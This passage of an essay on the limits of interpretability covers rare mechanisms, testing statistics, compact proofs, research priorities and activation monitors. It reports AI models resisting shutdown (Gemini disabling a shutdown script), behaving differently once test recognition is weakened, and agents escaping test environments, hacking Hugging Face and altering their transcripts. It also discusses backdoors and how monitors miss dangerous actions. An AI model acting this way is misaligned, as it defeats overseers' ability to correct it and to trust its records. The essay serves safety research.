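The second premise is reasonable if "effect" means effect on the average loss, but it does not imply that the explanation has captured most of what the network has learned. Bushnaq points out that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

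The third premise fails because of rare mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism acts on one token in a million and changes the loss there by 10. Omitting it changes the average loss by 0.00001, so an explanation that raises the average loss by 0.05 could be missing 5,000 such mechanisms. AI Frontiers argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions, which are often where the risks are. The fourth premise fails under distribution shift, when new inputs make an omitted detail matter more.

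The argument is still useful for some purposes. The third premise hardly matters to someone who wants to replace part of a model with an approximation that uses less compute and who cares only about average performance on familiar text, but it is needed to rule out a backdoor.

### What a clean record proves

More testing can help with rare failures, but the cost rises quickly. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is

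p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For a model that people will use 100 million times, this gives:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

The same proportionality makes rare errors expensive to find by intervening on a network.

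The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face. This assumption can be badly wrong. A thousand tests of Sonnet 4.5 without misbehaviour would have put its failure rate below 0.3%, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time once researchers had weakened its recognition of tests. Because they did this by altering the model's activations, the 8% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use either. The average rate is even less informative when an attacker can choose the inputs.

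In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To establish this by testing alone, researchers would need to see the safeguard stop about 3,000 realistic attempts by a deceptive model without a failure. Such attempts are hard to collect, and attempts by more capable future models don't exist yet.

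### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can cover every input without running the network on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such proofs to establish lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Each bound guarantees that a model is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

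The most obvious proof tries all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs of four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation may allow a shorter proof. For example, if the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could use the weights to compare how much attention each number attracts, which involves only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and check the copying separately.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this becomes a general test. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation makes the calculation short and the bound close to the true accuracy. The program uses the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, and it is much harsher than setting the omitted activations to their average. A bad explanation therefore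 can't make the bound false, though it can make it too weak to be useful.

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism makes proofs shorter, and that the tightness of a proof's bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. Bounds loosened when a proof left out calculations without adequately accounting for them.

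The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 1, and the explanation omits 400 contributions to this lead, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about √400 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the answer almost certainly stays the same. But if they all reduce the lead, they reduce it by 4 and the answer changes. A proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for this worst case.

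If the errors followed a pattern, such as cancelling in pairs, researchers could add the pattern to the explanation and prove a much smaller total error. Without a pattern, the proof has to either calculate every error, which makes it long, or assume the worst case, which makes the bound weak. Errors also compound as the network multiplies one matrix by the next. An allowance of 10% error in each matrix grows to 33% after three matrices and 573% after 20.

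These transformers had only one layer of attention and no blocks of ordinary neurons. Even so, Gross and colleagues could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output, and their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights about the models. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the same method, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it for judging mechanistic explanations obtained by other means.

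Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which in the example would mean allowing for 0.2 instead of 4. This is reasonable if the signs are random for the inputs in question. But training may have aligned the signs for a few inputs, which is what a hidden trigger would look like. A typical-case estimate could support the claim that a circuit suffices for a task, but it would be weak evidence that a dangerous tendency is absent.

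### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Some researchers think that in large networks, every abstraction above directions and simple functions of directions leaks badly. If so, a description in terms of goals or plans would be unreliable, and a description in terms of directions would be too long for anyone to understand as a whole. This is plausible if a good abstraction has to predict all of a network's behaviour accurately. But our descriptions of people, companies and markets also leak badly by that standard, and we still find them useful. A less accurate description can be worth having if it predicts which unfamiliar situations are dangerous, even though it can't guarantee that there are no others.

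An AI Frontiers article goes further and calls full reverse engineering a misguided goal. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. The article argues that if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far simpler. It recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing molecules.

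This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete explanation, but leaks are also a problem for the alternative. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because their effects average out, but the effects of a network's details don't always average out. The article's claim in May 2025 that interpretability had produced almost no returns also looks too harsh now, given later audits of Claude models.

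*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post giving the personal view of a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal of full understanding. It compares this to using a debugger instead of printing a program's values one at a time. A debugger can expose wrong assumptions that nobody had thought to check. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when a new model is about to break it.

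According to the post, this is still far away. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests, on which they have made progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average over all kinds of training text, rather than over examples of the task. But they come from models trained to be easy to interpret, which makes the comparison less fair. Cammarata is optimistic about ordinary models too, because most of their neurons seem understandable. However, understanding each neuron would not by itself show what their small effects add up to.

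I think the most serious objection comes from a comment on the post. Nobody could hold all of a model's detail in mind, so perhaps the goal should be that a person can answer any particular question given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change it, so they would again need all the detail. A well-supported answer is a more realistic goal, but even that is hard to reach. When researchers remove one component, for example, others may compensate and hide what it did. The commenter still wants this research to continue, partly because its methods may carry over better to very different AI systems.

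Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, that partial understanding had already proved useful, and that artificial general intelligence might arrive fairly soon. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and tries simple methods first. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes another reason from the announcement, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working in complex environments.

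The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows why it values such tasks. For months, the researchers improved reconstruction scores without learning much about whether SAEs would be useful. They had also predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of input, but when they tested this, it was mostly false. SAEs were useful, however, for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

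The team could sometimes investigate a behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour in that setting, but it can't show that the model would never resist shutdown for another reason.

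A tool can also succeed on a test task for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by such scores will crowd out understanding, because only methods that beat simple baselines will survive. DeepMind's team replies that a task can itself measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. Success would show that their tools can find one planted goal, but not that a model has no others. The team doesn't think ambitious research should stop, so much of this disagreement is about how many people should work on it.

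Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

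An incident in July 2026 shows the limits of written reasoning. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry recounts that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts, and that METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. According to the published reports, nobody examined the main model's activations.

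Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence these monitors provide, since they can often detect a dangerous thought, but finding none doesn't show that there is none.

Such a monitor can still be useful as a second check. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and misses 10% of dangerous actions, while another reads its activations and misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of dangerous actions get past both. But if the activation monitor misses everything the first one misses, the figure stays at 10%. Nanda similarly argues for interpretability as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods.
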